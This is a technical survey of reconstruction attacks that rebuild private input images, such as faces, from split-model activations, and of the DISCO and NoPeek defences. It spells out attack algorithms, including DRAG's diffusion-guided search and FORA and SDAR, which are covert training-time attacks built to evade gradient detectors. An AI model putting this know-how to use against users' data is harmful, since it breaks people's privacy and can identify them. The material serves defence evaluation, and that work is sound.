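# Comparing defences against reconstruction from split-model activations: DISCO, NoPeek and the attacker assumed

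## What a split model sends to the server, and how reconstruction is scored

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A user's device computes the first layers and sends their output, the activation, to a server instead of the raw input. The server computes the remaining layers, so phones, cameras and drones can use networks that are too large for them to run alone. In a reconstruction attack, the server rebuilds a recognisable version of the input image from the activation alone. This works in many cases, even though people often assume the image is protected because it never leaves the device. Two of the proposed defences are DISCO, which removes some channels of the activation before the device sends it, and NoPeek, which trains the network so that its activations depend less on the input. Which protects better depends partly on what the attacker knows about them.

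### Split inference and split learning

Suppose a phone takes a photograph x of a face and an app has to classify it. The developer has cut the app's network after a chosen layer, the split point. The layers before the cut form the client model f_c, which runs on the phone, and the layers after it form the server model f_s. The phone computes the activation h = f_c(x) and sends it to the server, which computes the answer y = f_s(h) and returns it.

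Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, ran this arrangement on 48 by 48 pixel images of faces, using ResNet-18, a common image classifier. A colour image of that size consists of 6,912 numbers, and its activation at their split point had 4,608, arranged as 128 channels of 6 by 6. Each channel holds one learned filter's responses over a coarse grid covering the image.

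*Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that transport encryption protects the activation only while it travels. It does not protect against the server, which has to read the activation to finish the computation unless the system uses resource-intensive methods that compute on encrypted data.

Split learning cuts the network in the same way, but the server also takes part in training. In the basic form that Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, the client sends the activation of a training example. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss L and returns the gradient ∂L/∂h, which the client uses to update f_c. In split inference, training is over and the server returns no gradient.

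A server that takes part in training can shape the client model. In feature-space hijacking, for example, a malicious server returns false gradients that steer f_c towards activations the server can already invert. *LightSplit* (2026), a defence for split learning, covers attacks during training but excludes attacks on a deployed model. A good result against attacks during training is therefore weak evidence that a defence protects a deployed model, and vice versa.

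Studies of split inference mostly assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and returns correct predictions but also tries to reconstruct the input from what it legitimately receives. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), a study of split language models, the server may not alter a prediction or take any other active step. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, note that passive attacks are harder to detect than active ones.

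### Why activations can be inverted

Ordinary training does not require a network to discard information about its input. A classifier learns to label faces correctly, and the early filters it uses to do this respond to edges, colours and textures while preserving their positions on the grid. An attacker who holds f_c can search for an image whose activation matches the one received. With enough pairs of images and activations, an attacker can instead train an inverse network that maps activations back to images.

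More than one input usually matches the activations. For example, many networks set negative values to zero after each layer, so different inputs can give the same output. The attacker chooses among the matching inputs using an image prior, which is knowledge of what images look like.

A deeper split point usually makes the attack harder. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot add information about the input. Writing I(X; H) for the mutual information between the input and an activation, successive layers obey

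I(X; H₁) ≥ I(X; H₂) ≥ I(X; H₃) ≥ …

By the data processing inequality, a deeper layer's activations can't contain more information about the image than the earlier activations they are computed from. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, give a more concrete reason why reconstruction gets harder with depth. The activation grid becomes much smaller than the image, and information about the class gradually replaces spatial detail.

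But the inequality does not determine how fast information is lost. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder could recover from that layer's output in nine convolutional networks. Excluding layers with 1-by-1 filters, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. How much a layer compressed its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. These figures measure recovery of each layer's input, not of the original photograph.

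Liu and colleagues attacked whole images and found that reconstruction error rose abruptly at different depths in different networks. A 152-layer residual network, whose skip connections carry each block's input past the block, allowed accurate reconstruction up to block 48. The error rose sharply at block 49, where the grid shrinks to 4 by 4. In VGG19, which has no skip connections, the rise came earlier, with the error doubling between blocks 30 and 39. A six-layer vision transformer, which carries a separate vector for each of 256 image patches through every layer, showed no such rise. Liu and colleagues conclude that depth helps only if the network is split after the point where its activations begin to represent the class instead of the image. In residual networks that point can come too late to be practical, because the device would have to hold over 78 per cent of the parameters, compared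 with 2.5 per cent for VGG19.

The protection that depth gives also varies with the attacker. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) attacked the image encoder CLIP-ViT-B/16 and measured, among other things, the similarity between a pre-trained vision network's features for the original image and for the reconstruction. For an early attack with a simple smoothness prior, this similarity fell from 0.97 at layer 0 to 0.65 at layer 12. The paper's own attack, which takes its prior from a pre-trained diffusion model, scored 0.93 at both layers. The test set had only ten images from each of three collections, but the gap between the two attacks at layer 12 is wide.

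### What the attacker knows

Papers often sum up the attacker in one word, such as "white-box", which describes the attacker's access to the client model. This access has three levels.

A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters of f_c. Li and colleagues observe that the service provider typically has this access because it holds the whole model before splitting it, and many applications now use a frozen encoder that anyone can download. A black-box attacker can only submit images to f_c and record the activations. In *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), the attacker collects image-activation pairs in this way and trains an inversion model on them. A query-free attacker cannot submit images to f_c and has to build a substitute for it from the activations that clients send. The server in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), an attack on split learning, is a query-free attacker.

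A defence may be a separate component that acts on the activation after f_c has produced it. An attacker who knows the parameters of f_c may therefore not know that a defence is running, what rule it follows, or what choice it made for a particular input, such as the mask of removed channels. Two studies that both use the word "white-box" tested attackers who differed in this knowledge. Lei and colleagues began with an attacker who had full white-box access to the client model but knew neither DISCO's pruning component nor its mask. The server in Hoefler and colleagues' study knew both the client model and the rule for deciding which values to keep.

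An attacker who has every parameter of the client model f_c can still fail to reconstruct the input if they don't know that the defence has set some channels to zero. Suppose it has zeroed half of them, and the attacker searches for an image whose activation matches the one the server received. The true photograph, put through f_c, gives non-zero values in those channels, so it counts as a poor match and the search moves away from it.

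An evaluator chooses a fixed attack beforehand and runs it unchanged against every defence, but alters an adaptive attack to exploit how a particular defence works. Fixed attacks take little effort and test all defences under the same conditions. If one fails, though, the evaluator can't tell whether the information is gone or the attack used the wrong method to recover it. Adaptive attacks reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it, because a better adaptation may always exist. They don't have to rely on inside knowledge, since an attacker may be able to infer what the defence did from the activation.

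A similarity score measures a defence against a particular attack, and the choice of attack can affect the score more than anything else. In one experiment, Hoefler and colleagues transmitted only the mask, which gives the positions of the largest 5 per cent of values but not the values themselves. A white-box search for a matching face reached 0.076 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy. An inverse network trained on pairs of masks and faces reached 0.751 on the same masks.

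### Scoring a reconstruction

The simplest score is mean squared error (MSE), the average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all pixel values, where x is the original image and x̂ is its reconstruction. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1, *MAUI* (2025) gives it as −10 log₁₀ MSE, so an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to 20 decibels, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. MSE values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same pixel scale. Li and colleagues report errors as high as 1.048, which is impossible if all pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

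The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and MS-SSIM repeats the comparison at several resolutions. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a pre-trained network and measures the distance between the resulting activations. DINO similarity, used for the figures of 0.97 and 0.65 above, also uses a pre-trained network but compares the images as wholes.

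| Score | Better reconstruction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | lower | whether anyone could recognise the result; it favours a blur over a sharp image slightly out of place |
| PSNR | higher | the same as MSE |
| SSIM, MS-SSIM | higher, at most 1 | who or what the image shows |
| LPIPS | lower | whether convincing detail is true or invented |
| DINO similarity | higher | exact layout, and differences between things of the same kind |

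For a defence the directions are of course reversed.

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that an inverse network trained on squared error returns roughly the average of all images that share the activation. This average is blurry wherever those images differ, but it scores well on PSNR because its pixel error is low. In their tests on the network ConvNeXt, two inversion methods had nearly the same PSNR (21.79 and 21.86) but very different LPIPS (0.431 and 0.201).

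Different scores can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. At layer 12 of CLIP-ViT-B/16, Lei and colleagues' inverse network beat their diffusion attack on MS-SSIM, 0.744 to 0.674. The diffusion attack won on LPIPS, where lower is better, by 0.186 to 0.362, and on DINO similarity by 0.933 to 0.666. Neither ranking is simply wrong. An attack with a strong image prior adds sharp detail that the activation did not determine, and that detail may improve a perceptual score even when it belongs to someone else's face. A score can also fail outright. Li and colleagues dropped NIQE, which rates how natural an image looks without comparing it to the original, after it gave its best rating to reconstructions that were almost noise.

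Reconstruction scores can agree poorly with human judgement. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) had five annotators judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable, and then ranked 14 classifiers by how much they leaked. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. Against the annotators' ranking, SSIM scored only 0.29 and LPIPS 0.40, while ranking by a good classifier's recognition accuracy on the reconstructions scored 0.70. The images came from attacks on training gradients, not activations, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the concern that these scores can differ from human judgement still applies.

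For faces, the harm is often identification, and Hoefler and colleagues measured it directly. They gave each reconstruction to the face-recognition network FaceNet and searched a gallery of 211 people, where a random guess is right 0.47 per cent of the time. From the mask alone, the right person came first in 24.5 per cent of searches, and in 20.8 per cent when the inverse network had never seen any of these people in training. SSIM followed identification only loosely, since a blurred face can score badly and still identify a person. Reconstructions from a wholly random mask scored 0.276, and those from real values put in random positions scored 0.290. Yet the right person was among the top five in 2.6 per cent of searches with the random mask and 11.6 per cent with the real values.

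### Privacy and utility

A privacy score means little without a measure of the defended model's utility, usually classification accuracy, because a phone that sent only zeros would leak nothing but give the server nothing to classify. Most defences have an adjustable strength, and measuring accuracy and leakage at each setting shows the defence's privacy-utility trade-off. Two defences can be compared fairly by their leakage at similar accuracy, or by their accuracy at similar leakage. The difficulty of the task also matters. Li and colleagues regard even a three-point loss of accuracy as unsatisfactory in their tests, because the task was a simple two-way classification and harder tasks might suffer more.

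A drop in accuracy does not prove that privacy has improved. When Hoefler and colleagues sent the largest 5 per cent of values in their true positions, the server classified 74.0 per cent of faces correctly, and FaceNet ranked the right person first in 24.9 per cent of searches. Sending the positions without the values cut accuracy to 63.0 per cent but identification only to 24.5 per cent. The server model, which had not been retrained, could no longer use information that the attacker's inverse network still recovered.

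## The main reconstruction attacks and what each assumes

An attacker who holds the client model f_c can treat reconstruction as a search problem. Having received the activation h∗, the attacker looks for the image x with the smallest value of

d(f_c(x), h∗) + λR(x)

The distance d measures how far the candidate's activation is from the one received. R(x) is the image prior, a penalty that grows as x looks less like a natural image, and λ sets its weight. The prior matters little after a shallow split point, where few images match the activation closely, and much more after a deep one.

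The search usually uses gradient descent. The attacker passes a candidate through f_c, uses backpropagation to find how a small change to each pixel would alter the distance d, adjusts the pixels to reduce it, and repeats this thousands of times. Backpropagation requires the parameters of f_c, so this is a white-box attack. For convolutional networks, d is typically the squared error between the two activations. For vision transformers, Lei and colleagues use 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each image patch, averaged over the patches.

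### From a smoothness rule to a face generator

The oldest of these attacks is regularised maximum likelihood estimation (rMLE), which Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee introduced in 2019. Its prior is total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ √((x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²)

Total variation is high for a picture of random speckles and low for one made of smooth patches. An attacker can favour reconstructions with low total variation without collecting any images. But this rule contains no information about what faces or dogs look like, so the attacker can't use it to fill in an eye that the activation leaves undetermined.

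Likelihood maximisation, which Singh and colleagues published in 2021 in the same paper as DISCO, keeps total variation and adds a second constraint. The attacker takes an untrained convolutional network G_θ, feeds it a fixed block of random noise ε, and searches over the network's weights θ instead of over pixels:

minimise over θ: d(f_c(G_θ(ε)), h∗) + λR(G_θ(ε))

Such a network produces edges and repeated textures more readily than speckle, so its structure acts as a prior even though it has never processed a photograph. The attacker again needs only f_c. Vision transformers cut the image into separate patches, so both attacks tend to leave visible seams on these models. Lei and colleagues therefore added a penalty on abrupt changes at the patch borders.

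GLASS, the attack by Li and colleagues, uses real image data by limiting its search to images that StyleGAN can generate. StyleGAN is a family of image generators, and many versions trained on faces are free to download. The generator first converts a random vector z into a style vector w. Copies of w then control the layers that produce the image, with the early layers setting its overall features and the later ones the details.

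GLASS searches in two stages. First, the attacker adjusts z, with a penalty that keeps it close to the normal distribution the generator's inputs came from in training. A small change in z alters many features at once, which helps the search escape poor solutions. The attacker then adjusts each copy of w separately (there are ten for a 64 by 64 image), which allows finer corrections. On a ResNet-18 split at its third block, GLASS reached an LPIPS of 0.140, against 0.298 for likelihood maximisation (lower is better).

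Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, extended the search to the generator's intermediate outputs. After finding a good w, they adjusted each block's output in turn, limiting how far it could move. At the deepest of three split points in a ResNet-18, this raised PSNR from GLASS's 20.3 decibels to 21.8. Without the limit, PSNR was only 18.7. Removing the limit makes it easier to match the activation but also lets the search move away from realistic faces.

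### DRAG and the diffusion prior

A StyleGAN trained on faces is little use for reconstructing photographs of other subjects, such as kitchens. DRAG, by Lei and colleagues, replaces it with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a general image generator that anyone can download.

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed form of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. At noise level t the noisy latent is a mixture

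zₜ = √αₜ z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

where z₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and αₜ falls towards 0 as t rises. The model contains a network ε_θ that predicts the noise in zₜ. DRAG starts from random noise and does the following at each level:

1. It estimates the finished picture. Subtracting the predicted noise gives ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) ε_θ(zₜ)) / √αₜ, which the decoder turns into an image x̂₀. The attack needs this estimate because f_c learned from clean images and responds unreliably to noisy ones.
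2. It passes x̂₀ through f_c, measures the distance to h∗, and finds by backpropagation which change in zₜ would reduce it.
3. It takes one denoising step, to level t − 1. An ordinary step of this kind also adds some fresh random noise. DRAG tilts that noise in the direction that reduces the distance, but keeps its length the same, so that the latent stays within the range the diffusion model can handle.
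4. It adds enough noise to return to level t, and repeats the first three steps. A single correction is rarely enough, because the distance has many dips and ridges.

Lei and colleagues used 250 noise levels with 16 updates at each, or 4,000 in all. A strong tilt matches the activation better but can make the picture less realistic, and the attack fails if the tilt is too weak. They also smoothed the corrections over time with Adam, a standard optimiser, and the results at deep layers were much worse without it.

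### Inverse networks and hybrids

He, Zhang and Lee also proposed the inverse network, which reconstructs each image in a single pass, without a search. The attacker trains a network g on public images and their activations to minimise the average of ‖g(f_c(x)) − x‖, and needs only queries to f_c to collect these pairs. Nearly all the computation is in training, before the first attack. Lei and colleagues trained their network for 100,000 iterations on batches of 256 images.

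An inverse network is faster than a search attack, but it produces one answer without checking it against h∗, as a search attack does for every candidate. It also depends on public images that resemble the private ones. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, showed that an attacker who has the parameters doesn't need real images. Many networks store the mean and variance of their activations from training. The attack generates 10,000 synthetic images whose activations match these statistics, then uses them to train a small inverse module for each block of the client model, starting from the first. On the network RepVGG-A0, it reached a PSNR of 18.8 decibels, against 10.9 for rMLE, and took about 0.015 seconds for four images, compared with 210 seconds for rMLE.

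Two hybrids use a trained network to give the search a better starting point. Li and colleagues found that at deep split points the first stage of GLASS often settles on the wrong face, and the second stage can't correct this. In GLASS++ a trained encoder maps the activation to the copies of w, and the search continues from there. At the third block of the ResNet-18, GLASS++ reached an SSIM of 0.833, against 0.685 for an inverse network alone. DRAG++ takes the blurred output of an inverse network, adds noise to match the level 30 per cent of the way along the schedule, and runs DRAG from that level. At 16 repetitions per level, this takes about 1,200 updates instead of 4,000.

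### What the attacker has to bring

Lei and colleagues measured the times below at the deepest split point of CLIP-ViT-B/16, on a server with RTX A6000 graphics cards.

| Attack | Access to f_c | Image data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | parameters | none | 20,000 updates, 6 min 42 s |
| Likelihood maximisation | parameters | none | 20,000 updates, 24 min 20 s |
| GLASS | parameters | a StyleGAN for similar images | 20,000 updates, 21 min 28 s (face generator) or 1 h 37 min (ImageNet generator) |
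| DRAG | parameters | a general diffusion model | 4,000 updates, 32 min 52 s |
| Inverse network | queries | auxiliary images | training once, then one pass per image |
| GLASS++ | parameters | a StyleGAN and auxiliary images | training once, then a search |
| DRAG++ | parameters | a diffusion model and auxiliary images | training once, then a shorter search |

A server operator could spend half an hour reconstructing one particular photograph, but not every frame from a camera that sends an activation each second. To watch everything, the operator would use an inverse network, perhaps keeping DRAG for frames that looked interesting. The "none" in the first two rows is also less of an advantage than it seems, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion. An evaluation that gives the attacker no strong image prior therefore assumes a restriction that hardly exists.

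### How much protection depth gives

Lei and colleagues attacked the undefended CLIP-ViT-B/16 after five different layers, on the thirty test images described earlier. The table gives DINO similarity.

| Attack | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.888 | 0.716 | 0.652 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.906 | 0.425 |
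| GLASS | 0.829 | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.674 | 0.455 |
| Inverse network | 0.994 | 0.946 | 0.787 | 0.713 | 0.666 |
| DRAG | 0.926 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.933 |
| DRAG++ | 0.923 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
| DRAG, bedroom model | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.815 | 0.725 |

At the first two split points, a strong prior brings no benefit. Likelihood maximisation, which uses no image data, beats DRAG there, possibly because DRAG's Stable Diffusion decoder can't reproduce every small detail. The order changes at deeper splits, as likelihood maximisation falls from 0.906 to 0.425 between layers 9 and 12, while DRAG loses only 0.03.

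An evaluator who had only the three older search attacks would have concluded that a split at layer 12 gave real protection. The activations are the same in every row of the table, so the evaluator would have reached that conclusion partly because the attacks were weak. GLASS did badly even though Lei and colleagues gave it a favourable set-up, with a generator trained on faces for the face images and one trained on ImageNet for the rest.

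Much of the image's layout was still in the activation at layer 12, although the older search attacks failed to recover it. DRAG's MS-SSIM there was far above that of rMLE (0.388) and the other two search attacks (about 0.25). The inverse network, which has no generator that could invent detail, scored higher than all of them. These layout scores are evidence that DRAG does more than generate plausible images that a vision network rates as similar to the original.

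The last row of the table shows the results when Lei and colleagues ran DRAG with a diffusion model trained only on photographs of bedrooms. At layer 12 its similarity fell from 0.933 to 0.7245, which is still higher than every older search attack, but only 0.07 above rMLE. At layer 9 it scored below likelihood maximisation. So most of DRAG's advantage at deeper layers comes from its general model of images rather than from the guided search. A service whose inputs are unlike anything in public image collections, such as an unusual kind of medical scan, might therefore be harder to attack, though that is a guess from one change of model. DRAG with its usual diffusion model still produced recognisable reconstructions when Lei and colleagues tested it on aerial photographs of land.

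Reconstruction quality fell more with depth on other networks. In CLIP-RN50, a convolutional model, DRAG's MS-SSIM fell from 0.932 after the first block to 0.521 after the fifth, and its DINO similarity fell from 0.945 to 0.900. In the transformer DINOv2-Base, the DINO similarity at layer 12 was 0.946.

Reconstruction quality need not fall steadily with depth. Dong and colleagues found that reconstructions from RepVGG-A0 were about equally good anywhere between the 8th and the 16th of its 22 blocks, so running those eight extra blocks on the device would have added almost no protection. They recovered recognisable images from a ResNet-50 after 42 convolutional layers. After RepVGG-A0's final, fully connected layer, only the main colour of the picture remained. Reconstruction quality also depends on how the client model was trained. A ResNet-50 trained without labels gave better reconstructions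 than one trained in the usual way to classify.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict where the sharp losses come. Their indicator is the spread of activations within a class,

R_c² = (1/N_c) Σ ‖hᵢ − μ_c‖²

where the sum runs over the N_c images of class c and μ_c is their average activation. While a layer still represents individual pictures, two photographs of different cats have quite different activations. Once it represents little more than "cat", they lie close together and R_c² drops. A developer can compute this for every layer from labelled images, without running an attack, and split the network after the drop. The number is a guide within one network and not a measure of leakage as such. Dividing all the activations by ten would cut R_c² a hundredfold, and an attacker could simply multiply them back.

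They then strengthened their attack to test whether the protection held. For activations from either side of the jump in the 152-layer residual network, they added attention layers to the inverse network and processed the activations before inversion. At block 40, before the jump, the error fell from 0.0182 to 0.0119, a gain of 1.9 decibels. At block 50, after the jump, it fell only from 0.0570 to 0.0493, or 0.6 decibels. After such a jump, the inverse network often produced something entirely wrong. One trained on handwritten digits tended to draw shapes like a zero when given deep-layer activations of handwritten Japanese characters.

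This is better evidence than a single fixed attack would give, but all the attacks in these tests were trained inverse networks. DRAG's DINO similarity was far higher than the inverse network's at layer 12 of CLIP-ViT-B/16, so a result against one kind of attack may not hold for another. CLIP was also trained to match pictures with captions rather than to classify pictures, and may never go through the change that Liu and colleagues describe. It is not known whether a diffusion attack could reconstruct inputs from beyond block 49 of their residual network. The position of the jump also depends on the data. In VGG19 it came later, at around block 43, for the Japanese characters, which are mostly blank background.

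### Attackers who lack the parameters

Without the parameters, the attacker can't backpropagate through f_c, so it has to search by trial and error. Li and colleagues ran GLASS this way and obtained useful information within 2,000 iterations. Qiu and colleagues compared attacks with and without the parameters. For the search without them, they used covariance matrix adaptation, which tries a batch of candidates, compares their activations with h∗ and draws the next batch nearer to the best ones. At the shallowest split point of the ResNet-18, GLASS reached 29.3 decibels with the parameters and 18.4 without them, while Qiu and colleagues' own attack reached 33.1 and 19.3. At the deepest split point, the two attacks reached only 13.4 and 14.3.

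These figures make black-box access look safer than it is. On the same kind of model, their inverse network, which needs only queries and public images, scored 25.1 decibels at the shallowest split point and 20.8 at the deepest. An evaluator testing a black-box attacker should therefore train an inverse network, not just run GLASS without gradients.

A query-free attacker has even less to work with. Li and colleagues adapted GLASS to this case by adding model fine-tuning and a restricted latent space, which raised SSIM from 0.152 to 0.392 at the second block of the ResNet-18. The attack still recovered some of the input, though far less than GLASS++ did one block deeper with access to the parameters.

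### Attacks during training

In split learning, the server has no access to the client's network f_c, but it receives activations throughout training and can use them to build a substitute over time. The most direct method is feature-space hijacking, which Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi described in 2021. The server uses auxiliary images to train its own encoder and a decoder that inverts it. It then sends the client false gradients that train f_c to imitate the encoder, until the decoder also works on the client's activations.

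The false gradients the server returns make hijacking detectable. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested hijacking against a detector called Gradients Scrutinizer, which checks how similar the returned gradients are to one another and stops training if the score falls below a threshold. The detector caught the attack early enough that the reconstructions were poor. The paper's own attack, FORA, does not alter the gradients. In parallel with the real training, the server trains a substitute client on auxiliary images so that its activations become statistically indistinguishable from those the real client sends. The server measures similarity with a discriminator, which is a network trained to tell the two sets of activations apart, and with a direct statistical distance between them. When training ends, the server trains an inverse network on the substitute and applies it to the client's last activations.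 The server doesn't need to know the architecture of f_c or the labels.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, FORA reached an SSIM of 0.926 at the first of four split points, 0.830 at the second and 0.622 at the third, but failed at the fourth, with 0.030. PCAT, an earlier passive attack, scored 0.853, 0.642, 0.291 and 0.121 at the same points, although PCAT's server held 5 per cent of the client's private images.

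Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, present SDAR, a similar attack in which the server again trains a substitute for f_c and a decoder for the substitute. In the simplest version, the substitute is trained only to work well with the server model on the server's own images. The decoder then inverts the substitute almost perfectly but fails on the real client, because two networks can do the same task with quite different activations. SDAR adds one discriminator that pushes the substitute's activations to resemble the client's, and another that pushes the decoded images to resemble real ones. In standard split learning, where the server holds the training labels, SDAR uses those too.

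They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer residual network, splitting the network after its fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh block. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the table gives the mean squared error.

| Blocks on the client | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

With seven blocks on the client, which is 15 of the 20 layers, SDAR still did slightly better than PCAT did with four. Removing the activation discriminator raised SDAR's error at seven blocks to 0.0579, about the level of PCAT, while removing the image discriminator raised it only to 0.0234. Matching the client's activations, which is also the idea behind FORA, therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. SDAR's reconstructed images were only slightly worse than those from hijacking, and the client's own task trained normally, whereas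 hijacking slowed it badly.

SDAR and PCAT require little computation from the server. A training iteration took 0.174 seconds with SDAR and 0.132 with PCAT. UnSplit, an older passive attack that searches for the images and the client's parameters together, took almost two hours per iteration and recovered nothing recognisable. SDAR worked almost as well without knowing the architecture of f_c. Its error at seven blocks was 0.0258 when it used a substitute of a different design.

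The server does need suitable auxiliary images, but a less suitable set weakened the attacks much more in some experiments than in others. Cutting SDAR's auxiliary set to a twentieth the size of the client's data raised the error only to 0.0297. Leaving ten of CIFAR-100's hundred classes out of the set raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. FORA did equally well on CIFAR-10 whether its auxiliary images came from the same collection or a related one. On faces, however, its SSIM was 0.777 with images from the same collection and 0.476 with faces from another, perhaps because face collections differ in how their pictures are cropped and aligned.

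Zhu and colleagues also varied the network's width, the number of filters in each layer. Doubling it made reconstruction better and halving it made reconstruction worse, since a wider layer sends more numbers about the same picture. A deep split in a wide network may therefore leak more than one would expect from its depth alone. They argue that earlier attacks looked strong partly because they were tested on unusually wide and shallow targets. PCAT's original tests, for example, used networks with up to 512 filters for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and left at most four convolutional layers on the client.

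Both FORA and SDAR reconstruct training images. A server that kept its decoder could presumably still use it after deployment, because f_c stops changing when training ends. A client that took part in split learning may therefore face a better-equipped attacker at inference than the label "query-free" implies.

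## How DISCO and NoPeek work

All reconstruction attacks start from the activation, so a defence has to change it in a way that harms the attacker more than the server. DISCO removes channels after an ordinary client model has run, whereas NoPeek changes how the client model is trained. Both methods came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Praneeth Vepakomma, Abhishek Singh and Ramesh Raskar worked on them.

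### One image through DISCO

*DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2020) found that many channels in a face classifier's activations held much the same information. Individual channels also kept the layout of the face, especially after a shallow split point. If a device deleted half of such channels, an attacker could rebuild the whole picture from the other half. The DISCO method therefore rearranges the image before the client model processes it, so that different channels start out with different parts of the picture.

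A photograph of 112 by 112 pixels goes through these steps on the device:

1. The spatial decoupler cuts the photograph into 64 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. It enlarges each square to 112 by 112 and passes it through a convolutional layer with 64 filters.
2. Each square now has 64 channels. DISCO averages them into one, then stacks the 64 averages. In the resulting stack, one channel might come from the left eye and another from a piece of background.
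3. The client model turns the stack into an unpruned activation ĥ.
4. A further network, the filter-generating network, takes ĥ and gives each channel i a score sᵢ.
5. A threshold turns the scores into a mask b, with bᵢ = 1 for a channel to keep and bᵢ = 0 for one to remove.
6. The device multiplies each channel by its mask value, hᵢ = bᵢĥᵢ, and sends the result h to the server.

The pruning ratio R is the share of channels that the device sets to zero. With 128 channels and R = 0.6, the device would zero about 77 and leave the other 51 unchanged from ĥ.

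A hard threshold would block training, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged and so gives backpropagation nothing to follow. DISCO therefore first passes each score through a steep but smooth curve,

mᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sᵢ/0.03))

A score of 0.1 gives 0.97 and a score of −0.1 gives 0.03, so the values are nearly binary but still have a slope.

The decoupler's effect may not last until the split point. Singh and colleagues built the client model from a standard ResNet-18, and an ordinary convolutional layer computes each output channel from all its input channels. After a few layers, a single channel can contain information from all 64 squares. Training might keep the squares partly separate, but the architecture doesn't force it to. Stacking 64 averages from 64 squares gives an output of the same shape as a 64-filter layer run over the whole photograph, so a developer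 can switch the decoupler off without altering the rest of the network.

DISCO also requires a good deal of computation on the device. The first layer must process 64 full-size images instead of one, and the filter-generating network is based on a ResNet-18. Singh (2021), whose thesis *Distributed and Private Computation for Inference* includes the DISCO work, describes the pruning network's overhead as high and lists it among the things to improve.

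### What each loss trains

Nobody can label channels as private or harmless in advance, so DISCO learns the scores by playing the filter-generating network against a simulated attacker. This attacker is a decoder a, which receives the pruned activation h and tries to output the original image x. Two losses measure how the server and the simulated attacker are doing:

L_util = E[ℓ(f_s(h), y∗)]

L_priv = E[‖a(h) − x‖₁]

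Here E is the average over the training images, y∗ is the correct label, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute pixel errors. A low L_util means that the server classifies well, and a high L_priv means that the attacker reconstructs badly. Writing θ_c, θ_s, θ_a and φ for the parameters of the client model, the server model, the simulated attacker and the filter-generating network, the full objective is

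min over φ of [ max over θ_a of (−L_priv) + ρ · min over θ_c, θ_s of L_util ]

The simulated attacker maximises −L_priv, which minimises its own error. The filter-generating network is then trained to produce masks that keep this error high and the task loss low. The constant ρ sets the weight of accuracy relative to privacy.

| Component | Task loss L_util | Attacker's error L_priv | Runs after deployment |
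|---|---|---|---|
| Client model | lowers it | no effect on its training | on the device |
| Filter-generating network | lowers it | raises it | on the device |
| Server model | lowers it | no effect on its training | on the server |
| Simulated attacker | no effect on its training | lowers it | nowhere |

The client model's row is unusual because Singh and colleagues deliberately did not train the client model against the simulated attacker. Adversarial training, a separate defence, does train the client model this way. Singh and colleagues first trained the client and server models for accuracy, then trained the filter-generating network together with the server model and the simulated attacker.

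The DISCO paper gives several reasons for keeping the filter-generating network separate from the client model. A network that can't rely on the client model to hide things must learn to find the revealing channels itself, so it should work better with other client models. A developer could also train several such networks for one client model, such as one that hides race and another that hides eyeglasses, and different companies could pick the one they need. Finally, a device can change R after deployment if the server model has already been trained with different values of R, whereas adversarial training fixes the balance between privacy and accuracy once training ends.

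Separation also leaves the unpruned activation ĥ unprotected, because the client model is trained only to classify. Any privacy DISCO gives must come from the decoupler and the channels it prunes.

The filter-generating network computes a new mask for every image because how much a filter reveals varies from image to image. A filter that detects spectacle frames, for example, may reveal a lot about one person and almost nothing about another. A fixed mask would have to remove that filter's channel for everyone or for no one. However, a mask that depends on the image can itself carry information about the image, and the server can usually work out the mask from which channels contain only zeros.

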